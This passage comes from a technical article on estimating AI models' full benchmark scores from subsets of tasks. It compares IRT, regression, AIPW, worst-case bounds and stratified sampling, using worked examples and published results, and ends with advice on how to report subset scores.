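One way to choose the subset is to look for tasks that nearly the same set of models solves, since running more than one of them adds little. *Anchor Points* (2023) found such correlations between many pairs of tasks and concluded that modern benchmarks contain many redundant tasks. Its method sorts the tasks into clusters, runs one representative task, the anchor point, from each, and weights each result by the size of its cluster.

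Suppose a benchmark's 500 tasks fall into three clusters of 250, 150 and 100, each represented by one task, its anchor point. A new model that solves the first two anchor points and fails the third gets an estimated score of (250 + 150)/500, or 80%. Real subsets have dozens or hundreds of anchor points, so one unlucky answer changes the estimate less.

The clusters depend on which earlier models the evaluator happens to have. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the procedure with different sets of earlier models on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. The chosen tasks changed so much that the estimates fell into two separate groups.

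### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from standardized testing, including exams such as the SAT. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question. In its two-parameter version, a model with ability θ solves a task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

The task's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it. Its discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance rises around that point. For a task with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, the chance is 12% at an ability of 0, 50% at 1 and 88% at 2. With *a* = 0.5, the chances at those abilities are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the task separates weak models from strong ones much less well.

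The information that one result gives about ability is *a*²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. An evaluator therefore learns little from a task that the model is almost certain to solve or almost certain to fail.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used IRT for both steps. They wrote the exponent as −αθ + β, which is the same formula with α = *a* and β = *ab*. They also allowed for several abilities at once, so a model could be good at one kind of task and bad at another. Their method has four stages:

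1. Estimate α and β for every task from the earlier models' results.
2. Group tasks with similar values and pick an anchor point from each group.
3. Run the new model on the anchor points and find the ability that best fits its results.
4. Use that ability to calculate the model's chance of solving each task it did not run.

The estimated full score is the number of tasks the model solved plus the sum of its chances of solving each task it didn't run, divided by the number of tasks in the benchmark. If a model solves 62 of the 100 tasks it runs, and its chances on the other 400 add up to 232, the estimate is 294 out of 500, or 58.8%.

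The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the formula fits the data. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore averaged it with the plain anchor-point estimate, giving the anchor points more weight when more tasks were run.

### Early results

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 395 models from a public leaderboard, treating three-quarters of them as earlier models and the rest as new ones. The average error was about 2 percentage points when they used 100 tasks in place of the roughly 14,000 in MMLU. The error stayed within 4 points for every model except one extremely weak one.

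The selected subset has 100 tasks, 140 times fewer than the full 14,000, and predicts the full MMLU score with an average error of about 2 points. For a model that solves 60% of MMLU, a random sample would need about 400 tasks to be this accurate. The method therefore needs roughly a quarter as many tasks as random selection.

The errors were about as small when the new models were the most recent on the leaderboard. But the recent models in the MMLU test had all come out within about three weeks, so they probably did not include a big jump in ability. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause errors, and recommended regularly updating the chosen tasks with results from newer models.

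*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) proposes Flash-HELM, a reduced version of the HELM benchmark collection designed only to rank models. Its "coarse-to-fine" procedure ranks every model roughly on a few tasks, then runs more tasks on the models near the top, since it rarely matters whether a weak model ranks 30th or 35th. For seven newly added models, it produced ranks very close to those from full runs while using up to 200 times less computing. The saving would be smaller for a frontier model, because models near the top are tested on the most tasks.

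### Regression on selected tasks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Each benchmark had complete results for at least 84 models, and each method could use a new model's results on 50 tasks.

One of the best methods drew 50 tasks at random and fitted a regression, which weights each task so that the weighted results match the earlier models' full scores as closely as possible. This reduced the average error from 4.8 points for the plain average to 2.9. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best reduced it only slightly further, to 2.7, while the tinyBenchmarks method had an error of 3.3. Most of the gain therefore came from the regression rather than the choice of tasks.

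In Zhang and colleagues' results, simply averaging the scores on 100 random tasks gave an average error of 3.3 points, the same as tinyBenchmarks on 50 tasks but worse than the best method's 2.7. This contradicts their claim that a random draw of twice as many tasks beats every method.

Bowyer and colleagues found that choosing tasks carefully does help if the formula is good as well. They used a technique called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). It starts with the task whose results are most informative about the earlier models' full scores, then repeatedly adds the task with the highest value of

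relevance / redundancy

Relevance is how much a task's result reduces uncertainty about the full score. Redundancy is how much, on average, the task's results overlap with those of the tasks already chosen. In practice, the technique mostly picks tasks of medium difficulty. For the second step, Bowyer and colleagues used a regression that also accounts for pairs of tasks, because solving both tasks in a pair can indicate more than the two successes do separately.

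With 30 earlier models and a tenth of each benchmark's tasks, mRMR had a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 for tinyBenchmarks and 3.5 for a plain average over randomly chosen tasks. With only 15 earlier models, mRMR could not reliably identify the informative tasks, and tinyBenchmarks was more accurate.

Few benchmarks have even that much data. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that the public repository Every Eval Ever had results for only 15% of possible model-benchmark pairs. More than half of all pairs of models had no benchmark in common.

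Item response theory (IRT) predicted scores very poorly when Helm and colleagues removed some results from HELM to imitate gaps in benchmark data. With eight results per model on each test, its average error was 34 points, compared with 9 for simply averaging the eight results. Helm and colleagues' own method compares the text of models' answers to similar questions, so the models need not have run the same tasks. An ensemble built on this method had an error of 7 points with eight results per test and 13 with one. Using that one result as the estimate gave an error of 29.

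### When the new model is stronger than the earlier ones

In most of these tests, the new models are a random selection from the same group as the earlier ones, so some earlier models are stronger than the model under test. An evaluator testing a new frontier model has no stronger models to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this situation by treating the weakest half of the models as the earlier ones and the best 30% as the new ones. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

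| Method | Similar models, 50 tasks | Stronger models, 50 tasks | Stronger models, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random draw, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 draws, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The two methods that did best on similar models were off by about 13 points on stronger ones, and running four times as many tasks barely reduced the error. Only AIPW, which takes the average score on a random sample of tasks and adjusts it using predictions from earlier models, was still more accurate than the unadjusted average.

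The 500-task example shows how a regression can go wrong. Suppose that no earlier model solved any of the 200 hard tasks. The regression then gives those tasks no weight, because they explain none of the differences between earlier models' scores. Each earlier model's full score was 60% of its solve rate on the easy tasks, since these make up 60% of the benchmark. For a new model that solves 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, the regression predicts 60% × 80% = 48%, but the full score is 60%. Running more tasks does not remove the error, because the regression still ignores successes on hard tasks. A plain average counts all tasks equally and is right on average.

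IRT has a milder form of the same problem. If every earlier model failed a task, their results show that it is hard but not how hard. The tinyBenchmarks estimate is probably less affected because a new model's estimated ability can exceed that of every earlier model, and because the estimate also uses the anchor-point results directly.

Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test on seven benchmarks, using a tenth of the tasks and 30 earlier models from the weakest half. They used an error measure that gives large misses extra weight, and also measured how well each method ranked the new models. The table converts their ranking measure into the share of model pairs ranked correctly.

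| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Pairs in order, similar | Pairs in order, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with regression on pairs | 1.9 | 11.4 | 92% | 76% |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 87% | 84% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.3 | 90% | 87% |
| Random draw, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 88% | 88% |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 88% | 88% |

The random draw again beat every method except AIPW, and it beat the elaborate ones by a wide margin. AIPW's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Bowyer and colleagues' own method was the most accurate for similar models, but for stronger models its error was about three times that of the random draw.

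Using only the weakest half of the models is a harsh test, since an evaluator would normally also have results from the previous best model. But mRMR's error was still 8.6 points when the earlier models came from the weakest 70%, compared with 3.8 for the random draw.

Predicting a model's full score from a subset is less of a problem when the model has a new developer or design than when it is stronger than the models used to make the prediction. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole model family, such as Qwen, and predicted its scores from the other models, their method's error hardly changed.

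Predictions that use much more information can also fail when the way models work changes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted how models would do on harder tasks by having language-model judges compare full records of how they solved easy ones. In tests on models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared prediction error was about a fifth of that from assuming every new model had the earlier models' average ability. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025.

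### Subsets of agent benchmarks

Good subsets would save the most money on agent benchmarks, where a single attempt can cost several dollars. But these benchmarks are harder to shrink, because they have fewer tasks and fewer agents have attempted every task.

OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) reports that a full run of GPT-5.4 on another such benchmark, CUA-World-Long, costs about $4,000.

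To reduce such costs, Aggarwal and colleagues shortened OSWorld and three similar benchmarks. They described each task by how well every earlier agent had done on it, then searched for a subset with the same mix of result patterns as the whole benchmark. To check a subset, they left out one agent at a time, chose the tasks using the others, and compared the left-out agent's score on the subset with its full score. They kept the smallest subset whose ranking of agents correlated at 0.95 or higher with the full ranking.

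| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 295 | 50 | 5.9 times |
| CUA-World | 143 | 26 | 5.5 times |
| MyPCBench | 184 | 38 | 4.8 times |
| OSWorld2 | 63 | 52 | 1.2 times |

OSWorld2, a harder successor to OSWorld, could hardly be reduced to a smaller subset. Leaving out one agent at a time is also a fairly easy test, because the remaining agents usually include some stronger than the one left out.

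Small subsets also make it hard to compare models with similar scores. On the 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6%, each at its low reasoning setting, a difference of less than two tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score varied by about 1.8 points over five repeats, but rerunning the same 50 tasks doesn't measure how well they represent the other 245.

### Ranking models and estimating scores

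A subset can rank models correctly and still give the wrong scores. For example, Ndzomga's filter for agent benchmarks keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, which some earlier agents solved and others failed. As the IRT formula implies, these tasks separate agents best.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy, 100 middling and 100 very hard tasks.

| | Easy | Middling | Very hard | Full score | Score on middling tasks |
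|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 60 | 5 | 53% | 60% |
| Agent B | 97 | 80 | 10 | 62% | 80% |
| Agent C | 99 | 95 | 15 | 70% | 95% |
| Agent D | 99 | 95 | 60 | 85% | 95% |

Running only the middling tasks ranks A and B correctly with a third of the attempts, but it overstates both scores and doubles B's apparent lead. It cannot separate C from D, because D's advantage lies entirely in the very hard tasks that the filter removed. A filter based on old results therefore has to change as agents improve.

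Even for ranking, the savings are modest. According to the Hugging Face article on evaluation costs, Ndzomga's filter cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5, far less than the 140-fold and 200-fold reductions reported for older benchmarks of short questions. With the filter, a $10,000 agent evaluation would still cost about $3,000 to $5,000.

A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs only a ranking, but judging whether an agent can do a job reliably or has passed a safety threshold requires the score itself. A high rank correlation alone does not show that a method predicts that score accurately.

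### Predicting benchmarks that a model has not run

An evaluator can also predict a model's score on a benchmark without running any of its tasks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. These scores fill 23% of a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

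A subset can predict the full score because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model capture most of the differences between models. The first tracks general capability, and the second separates models that do relatively well on coding and long documents from those that do relatively well on web research and competition mathematics.

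BenchPress predicts a score by adding four terms:

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

The offsets reflect how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is, while the correction reflects how well the model's particular strengths match what the benchmark tests. For percentage scores, the program makes this calculation on a logit scale, which replaces a score *s* with log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). A rise from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much on this scale as a rise from 50% to 55%, because gains near the top are harder to make.

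When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. GPT-5.5 had a slightly lower median error of 3.5 points when it was given the real names and the scores of five similar models. Without the names, its error rose to 4.7 points, so the better result may have come from memorized published results.

The predicted scores put 84% of all pairs of models in the right order, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

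**New releases.** To test BenchPress on new models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using only a few of each model's own scores and the scores of models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

These figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. Suppose a model has 21 published scores, the minimum for the test. With ten of them known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, and the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. Much of the apparent improvement from five known scores to ten could come from this way of counting. The same problem affects the headline result that five benchmarks can predict a model's other scores to within 3.9 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose those five benchmarks using the same scores they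 then predicted.

The test covered models released from shortly after DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) up to GPT-5.1 (November 2025). It left out the newest models in the table because BenchPress would have had almost all of the data when predicting them. The test therefore does not show how well BenchPress would have predicted the scores of the strongest models of May 2026, when data collection ended.

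BenchPress can flag some of its weak predictions by checking how much several prediction methods disagree and how many similar models and benchmarks the table contains. The 20% of predictions it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points.

Strong models were easier to predict than weak ones on average, despite the failures on stronger models, probably because most strong models in the table have others like them. Predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed a model's closest peers, or when they predicted the newest models from only the oldest ones. The first model with a new ability has no close peers, so its score may also be harder to predict.

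The published scores also come from different scaffolds and reasoning settings, and developers choose which results to announce. BenchPress therefore predicts roughly what score someone would publish, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

### Why predicted scores need a label

Suppose a model solves 70 of the 100 tasks it runs, and the formula gives a full score of 64%. The 70% measures only this model's performance on those tasks, while the 64% also depends on the results of earlier models and would have been different with a different set of them. A reader who sees only the 64% cannot tell that other models' results affected it.

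The usual error bar is also wrong for a predicted score. It covers random sampling error, but the 11-point errors on stronger models came from applying patterns from older models to a new kind of model.

Predictions also tend to hide what is unusual about a model. If a model is typical except for a serious weakness in one area, a prediction based on its other scores will be close to a typical model's score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos make a similar point about their own program, noting that running a benchmark can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data before.

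Predicted scores could also distort later predictions if someone adds them to a public table without labeling them, because the next prediction program will learn from them as if they were measured. Models will then look more alike than they are, and new predictions will seem more accurate when checked against the old ones.

A useful label for a predicted score would give the number of tasks run, the prediction method and the earlier models used to make the prediction. It could also state whether the new model solved more of the subset than any earlier model had, which is easy to check. If it did, the prediction extrapolates beyond the earlier models' results and is probably too low.

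## How should a result on a non-random subset be reported?

In the 500-task example, an evaluator ran 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and the model solved 70 of the 100. The model would score 60% on all 500 tasks, but the evaluator does not know this. The table lists six ways to report the run, starting with those that require the fewest assumptions.

| Method | What it assumes | Result | When it fails |
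|---|---|---|---|
| Subset score | Nothing | 70% of 100 tasks | Readers take it for the full score |
| Worst-case bounds | Nothing | 14% to 94% | Too wide to use when many tasks are missing |
| Reweighting by group | The tasks run in each group are typical of that group | 60% | They are not typical |
| Inclusion-probability weighting | Every task had a known chance of being run | 60% | The chances are wrong, or zero for some tasks |
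| Weighting plus predictions (AIPW) | Either the chances or the predictions are right | 60% | Both are wrong |
| Sensitivity analysis | A stated solve rate on the missing tasks | 54%, if that rate is 50% | The stated rate is wrong |

### Comparing models on shared tasks

The safest report is "solved 70 of the 100 tasks run, out of 500 in the benchmark". It is accurate however the 100 tasks were chosen, because it doesn't cover the other 400.

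A comparison of two models is safest on tasks that both of them ran. The evaluator looks at each shared task and counts those that only one model solved. If only the first model solved *u* of the *n* shared tasks and only the second solved *v*, then

difference = (*u* − *v*)/*n*

standard error = √( [(*u* + *v*)/*n* − ((*u* − *v*)/*n*)²] / *n* )

Suppose a second model runs the same 100 tasks and solves 81. It solves 16 that the first model failed and fails 5 that the first model solved, so it leads by 11 points. Pairing the results by task gives this lead a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval of 2 to 20 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would raise the standard error to 6.0 and widen the interval to −1 to 23. Miller recommends the paired method for this reason.

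If the second model is model B from the earlier example of a reversed ranking, its true lead is 12 points. The selection rule raised both models' scores by 9 or 10 points but changed the difference by only one. The errors do not always cancel so well. GPT-5 thinking did better than GPT-5 auto on the full MaterialFigBENCH set, but worse on the 35 tasks that other models had mostly failed.

The shared set can also be too small. Two evaluators who each draw 100 of 500 tasks at random will have only about 20 in common. Limiting the shared set to tasks that both models finished also excludes every task on which either model timed out, so the evaluator should decide how to count timeouts before looking for shared tasks.

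*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for ranking systems that have not all run the same benchmarks. It fills the gaps with rankings compatible with the observed results, then combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each system points for its position in each ranking. The method orders the systems but does not estimate their solve rates.

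Two scores announced in August 2025 are hard to compare because they cover different sets of tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports 74.5% on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two days later, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 of them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's scores cover only 477 tasks, but it doesn't give a Claude score for the same set. That score could be from 73% to 78%, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks Claude solved.

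### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way of reporting incomplete data without guessing what is missing. For a benchmark, the evaluator calculates the full score twice, first as if the model would fail every missing task and then as if it would solve them all:

lowest = solved/*N*

highest = (solved + not run)/*N*

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of tasks not run, so the bounds are of little use unless the run is nearly complete.

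| Run | Solve rate on tasks run | Coverage | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% of 484 | 97% | 57.9% to 61.1% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% of 477 | 95% | 71.5% to 76.1% |
| o3 high, ARC-AGI-1 | 82% of 37 | 37% | 30% to 93% |
| 500-task example | 70% of 100 | 20% | 14% to 94% |

The first row uses the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out. Epoch AI's limit of 3.2 points is the full distance between the bounds. Including the 16 tasks could lower a model's score by that much only if it solved every other task and none of them. GPT-5 Mini's score without them could be at most 1.9 points too high or 1.3 points too low. Its score on all 500 tasks was 59.9%, well inside the bounds.

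Bounds can also show whether the missing tasks could change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies inside GPT-5's bounds, so the two announcements do not establish which model did better on the full benchmark. GPT-5 would score higher if it solved at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks. At its usual rate it would solve about 17, giving it a lead of one or two tasks.

GPT-5's lead over o3 is more secure. OpenAI ran both on the same 477 tasks, and o3 solved 69.1%, about 28 fewer tasks than GPT-5. Even if o3 had solved all 23 missing tasks and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still be ahead by about five. For any two models with the same missing tasks, the order is certain if the lead, counted in tasks, is larger than the number missing. The bounds don't account for chance variation between attempts, so repeating both runs could give a different gap.

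An evaluator can narrow the bounds by adding an assumption that readers can judge. One such assumption is that the missing tasks are no easier for the model than the ones it ran, which means its full score can't exceed its subset score. This assumption is plausible when the missing tasks timed out. It lowers the upper bound for o3 on ARC-AGI-1 from 93% to 82%. o3 later scored 60.8%. In the 500-task example, the assumption narrows the range to 14% to 70%.

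Predictions can narrow the bounds further. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) combines bounds with a language model's guesses about the missing outcomes. In a partly simulated customer service dataset, simple guesses reduced the average distance between the bounds by about 89%. The guesses don't have to be very accurate, but methods of this kind generally require that, among cases with the same true outcome, the guess is unrelated to whether the result is missing. An evaluator who chose tasks based on an older model's results therefore could not use those results as the guesses.

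The same reasoning applies to results that may be wrong. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses related bounds for labels produced by language models and traces the approach to work by Joel Horowitz and Manski in 1995. If up to 5% of GPT-5's 477 results could be wrong in either direction, the bounds on its score would widen to 67% and 81%. On a benchmark with many faulty tests, grading errors can widen the bounds more than 23 missing tasks do.

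### Reweighting by group

If the evaluator knows which group each task belongs to, such as a subject or a software project, it can correct for having run too many tasks from some groups. It calculates the solve rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of the whole benchmark:

estimate = Σ (*N*<sub>g</sub>/*N*) × *p*<sub>g</sub>

Here *N*<sub>g</sub> is the number of tasks in group *g*, and *p*<sub>g</sub> is the solve rate on the tasks run from that group. In the example, the model solved 64 of 80 easy tasks and 6 of 20 hard ones, so the estimate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. This equals the score on the full benchmark, while the unweighted subset score of 70% is biased upward.

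With *n*<sub>g</sub> tasks run in each group, the standard error is

√( Σ (*N*<sub>g</sub>/*N*)² × *p*<sub>g</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>)/*n*<sub>g</sub> )

which is 4.9 points here, or 4.5 with the finite-population correction. The 20 hard tasks account for 70% of the variance, because each of them stands for ten tasks and each easy one for fewer than four. Anyone extending this run should therefore add hard tasks first.

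Reweighting fails if the tasks run within a group are not typical of that group. Suppose the evaluator ran the 20 hard tasks that finish fastest, and the model solved 10 of them instead of 6. The subset score would be 74% and the reweighted estimate 68%, still 8 points too high. Reweighting corrects the proportion of easy to hard tasks but not the bias in which hard tasks were run, and the evaluator could not detect that bias from the results.

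The groups used for reweighting have to separate tasks that are easy for the model from tasks that are hard for it, and human difficulty labels may not do that. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA Diamond was for 22 frontier models and found that this was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Subject was more informative, because chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. An evaluator who reweighted a subset of GPQA Diamond by the writers' labels might see little change in the score and wrongly conclude that the subset was unbiased.

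Using more groups makes the tasks within each group more alike but leaves fewer results per group. If the 20 hard tasks came from five subjects, each subject's solve rate would rest on about four results. A group with no results has no solve rate, so the evaluator has to merge it with a similar group or use worst-case bounds for it.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

Reweighting by group treats all the tasks in a group alike. A more general method gives each task its own weight, based on its inclusion probability *π*:

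estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *Y*/*π*, summed over the tasks run

*Y* is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. A task that had a one-in-ten chance of being run counts as ten tasks, because on average the evaluator left out nine similar tasks for each one it ran.

If the evaluator in the example drew tasks at random within each group, each easy task had an 80/300 chance of being selected and each hard task a 20/200 chance. Each solved easy task then counts as 3.75 tasks and each solved hard task as 10. The total is 64 × 3.75 + 6 × 10 = 300 out of 500, or 60% again. The two methods agree here because every task in a group had the same chance of selection, but they differ when the chances vary within a group.

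Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If a task had a 1% chance of being run and the model solved it, that single success would count as 100 tasks and add 20 points to the score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* when they adapted an earlier method that uses a small model to choose which questions to give a larger one, then weights each answer individually. The adapted method did no better than simple random sampling. The small model was sometimes confident about questions that the larger model was uncertain about. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, but when they were, their large weights dominated the estimate.

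### Adding predictions

Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) reduces this instability by starting from a prediction for every task. It then uses the results to correct the predictions:

estimate = (1/*N*) × [ Σ *m* over all tasks + Σ (*Y* − *m*)/*π* over the tasks run ]

Here *m* is the predicted chance that the model solves a task, perhaps from item response theory or an older model's results. The weights now apply only to the prediction errors, so the estimate has little random error if the predictions are good.

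Suppose the evaluator predicts that the new model will do as well as a cheaper one that solves 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. This predicts 230 solved tasks out of the benchmark's 500. Among the tasks run, the new model solved 8 more easy tasks and 4 more hard ones than predicted. Weighted to represent the full benchmark, these count as 30 and 40 more solved tasks, which brings the estimated total to 300, or 60%.

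The next table repeats the calculation with better and worse predictions. It also shows what happens if the evaluator wrongly assumes that every task had the same 20% chance of being run.

| Predicted solve rates (easy, hard) | Estimate with the right probabilities | Estimate assuming 20% for every task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% (correct) | 60% | 60% |
| 70% and 10% (the cheaper model's rates) | 60% | 58% |
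| 50% and 50% (uninformative) | 60% | 70% |

The estimate is right if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Statisticians call this double robustness. If both are wrong, the full bias can return, as in the bottom right cell.

An evaluator can seldom rely on the predictions, because formulas based on earlier models tend to underestimate a stronger one, and a frontier model is often stronger than all of them. But an evaluator who draws the tasks with a random number generator sets the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), which compares methods for experiments with incomplete outcomes, found that when the researchers controlled which outcomes to measure, augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) remained reliable even where its prediction model was wrong.

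Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use this property to choose tasks during a run. Their method works in four steps:

1. It uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's chance of solving each task.
2. It draws one task at random, giving higher probabilities to tasks whose results should be most informative. These tend to be ones the model is about equally likely to solve or fail.
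3. It runs the task, calculates an estimate with a formula like the one above, and updates its predictions.
4. It repeats this until the budget runs out, then averages the estimates.

The average is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the probability of every draw is known. In tests on two collections of benchmarks, the method matched the precision of a uniform random draw with as little as a fifth of the tasks.

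That is the best case, from large sets of questions with many earlier results. The 95% intervals are only approximate for small runs. A simple formula that guarantees 95% coverage would give an interval of plus or minus 157 percentage points after 1,200 draws, which is wider than the whole scale. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies a similar problem and finds that a uniform draw may do about as well as a carefully chosen one. For a benchmark of a few hundred agent tasks, a uniform draw is probably good enough.

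### When the probabilities are unknown or zero

If nobody drew the tasks at random, the evaluator has to estimate each task's probability of being run. For a run that ended at a deadline, for example, the evaluator could estimate this from the task's expected length. Survey statisticians estimate similar probabilities for volunteer samples. *Data Integration through outcome adaptive LASSO and a collaborative propensity score approach* (2021) gives a version of augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) that uses a second, random sample to represent the wider population. Evaluators don't need a second sample because they already have the complete list of tasks.

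Estimating each task's probability of being run can work well if the evaluator has recorded everything that affected which tasks ran. In simulations where this condition holds, *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* reports a relative bias between −1.6% and +0.7% with augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), compared with −4.7% to −8.5% for the unadjusted results. An evaluator can't test whether the condition holds in a real run. *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026) notes that when the estimated probabilities are wrong, the bias grows as those probabilities approach zero.

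Weighting the tasks that were run cannot account for tasks whose inclusion probability was zero, so any figure for those tasks comes entirely from the predictions. The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score are of this kind, since OpenAI used the same fixed set of 477 tasks for every run.

If some tasks can't be run, the evaluator can estimate the solve rate on the others from a random sample, then calculate the range of possible full scores. Suppose 50 of 500 tasks need software that the evaluator can't install, and a random sample of the other 450 gives an estimated solve rate of 62%. Those 450 tasks are 90% of the benchmark, so they contribute about 55.8 points. The missing 50 could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the full score is between about 56% and 66%, before allowing for sampling error.

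### Stratified random sampling

All of these corrections are easier if the evaluator plans for them. In stratified random sampling, the evaluator sorts the tasks into groups and then draws at random within each group. This costs no more than an ordinary random draw of the same number of tasks, unless the plan includes more of the expensive tasks.

For a 100-task run in the 500-task example, the evaluator would draw 60 of the 300 easy tasks and 40 of the 200 hard ones. This lowers the standard error from 4.4 points to 3.8, because the sample can no longer contain too many easy or hard tasks by chance. A simple random sample would need about 125 tasks to be as precise.

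Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate from a random sample is unbiased for any grouping, even an uninformative one, and any division of the budget, as long as every group gets at least one task. Estimating the standard error takes at least two tasks per group. A reweighted result from a non-random run can still be biased if the groups are poorly chosen.

The evaluator can also give more of the budget to groups with less predictable results. The best number of tasks for each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, a rule called Neyman allocation. In the example, this gives 57 easy tasks and 43 hard ones, which lowers the standard error by less than 0.02 points compared with the 60–40 split. The gain is larger when the model solves nearly all the tasks in one group and about half of those in another.

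Liu and colleagues applied a version of this rule to four question-answering benchmarks. They had a smaller model answer every question ten times, then grouped the questions by how much its answers varied. When they ran 70 questions on the larger model, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with a simple random sample. On average, their method needed 22.9% fewer questions to reach the same precision.

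Getting ten answers per question from the smaller model adds little cost when the questions are short. On an agent benchmark, where each attempt can cost several dollars, those answers could cost more than they save. Using published results from earlier models, or existing categories, is free.

An evaluator may deliberately run fewer tasks from an expensive group, so the run of 80 easy and 20 hard tasks can be a sensible plan. If the evaluator drew both sets at random and weights each group's result by its share of the benchmark, the estimate is unbiased, although its standard error is 4.5 points instead of 3.8. The results are misleading only if the evaluator reports the unweighted 70%.

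### Sensitivity analysis

An evaluator who has no useful groups and no reliable probabilities can still show how the full score depends on the missing tasks. With coverage *f*, subset score *s* and an assumed solve rate *q* on the missing tasks,

full score = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *q*

For the biased run, this is 14% + 0.8 × *q*.

| Assumed solve rate on the 400 missing tasks | Full score |
|---|---|
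| 0% | 14% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 70% (same as the tasks run) | 70% |
| 100% | 94% |

The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds. The true rate on the missing tasks is 57.5%, which gives 60%.

This is most useful for testing a specific claim. Suppose a rival model has a full score of 65% and the evaluator wants to claim that the new model is better. The formula shows that the new model would have to solve at least 64% of the missing tasks. It solved 70% of the tasks it ran, so the claim fails if the missing tasks are even moderately harder. A reader who knows that the evaluator skipped the slow tasks would have good reason to doubt the claim.

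The evaluator still needs a plausible range for *q*. The best evidence is usually a complete run of another model, but even that can mislead. On MaterialFigBENCH, six of the seven models with complete results scored 13 to 17 points higher on the full set than on the first 35 tasks. That range would predict a full score of 42% to 46% for the seventh, GPT-5 thinking, but it scored 55%. This was the highest full score of the seven, so a range based on weaker models was too narrow for it.

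### What a report should include

The statement below describes the 100-task run as a planned stratified sample. The details are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and setup | Model version, scaffold version, high reasoning setting |
| Tasks run and available | 100 of 500 |
| Selection rule | 80 drawn at random from 300 short tasks and 20 from 200 long ones, to save money |
| When the rule was fixed | Before the first attempt; random seed published |
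| Attempts | One per task |
| Budget cap | 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Timeouts, refusals and lost answers | 6 attempts reached the cap and count as failures; 2 lost connections, rerun once |
| Total cost | $1,100 |
| Subset score | 70 of 100 |
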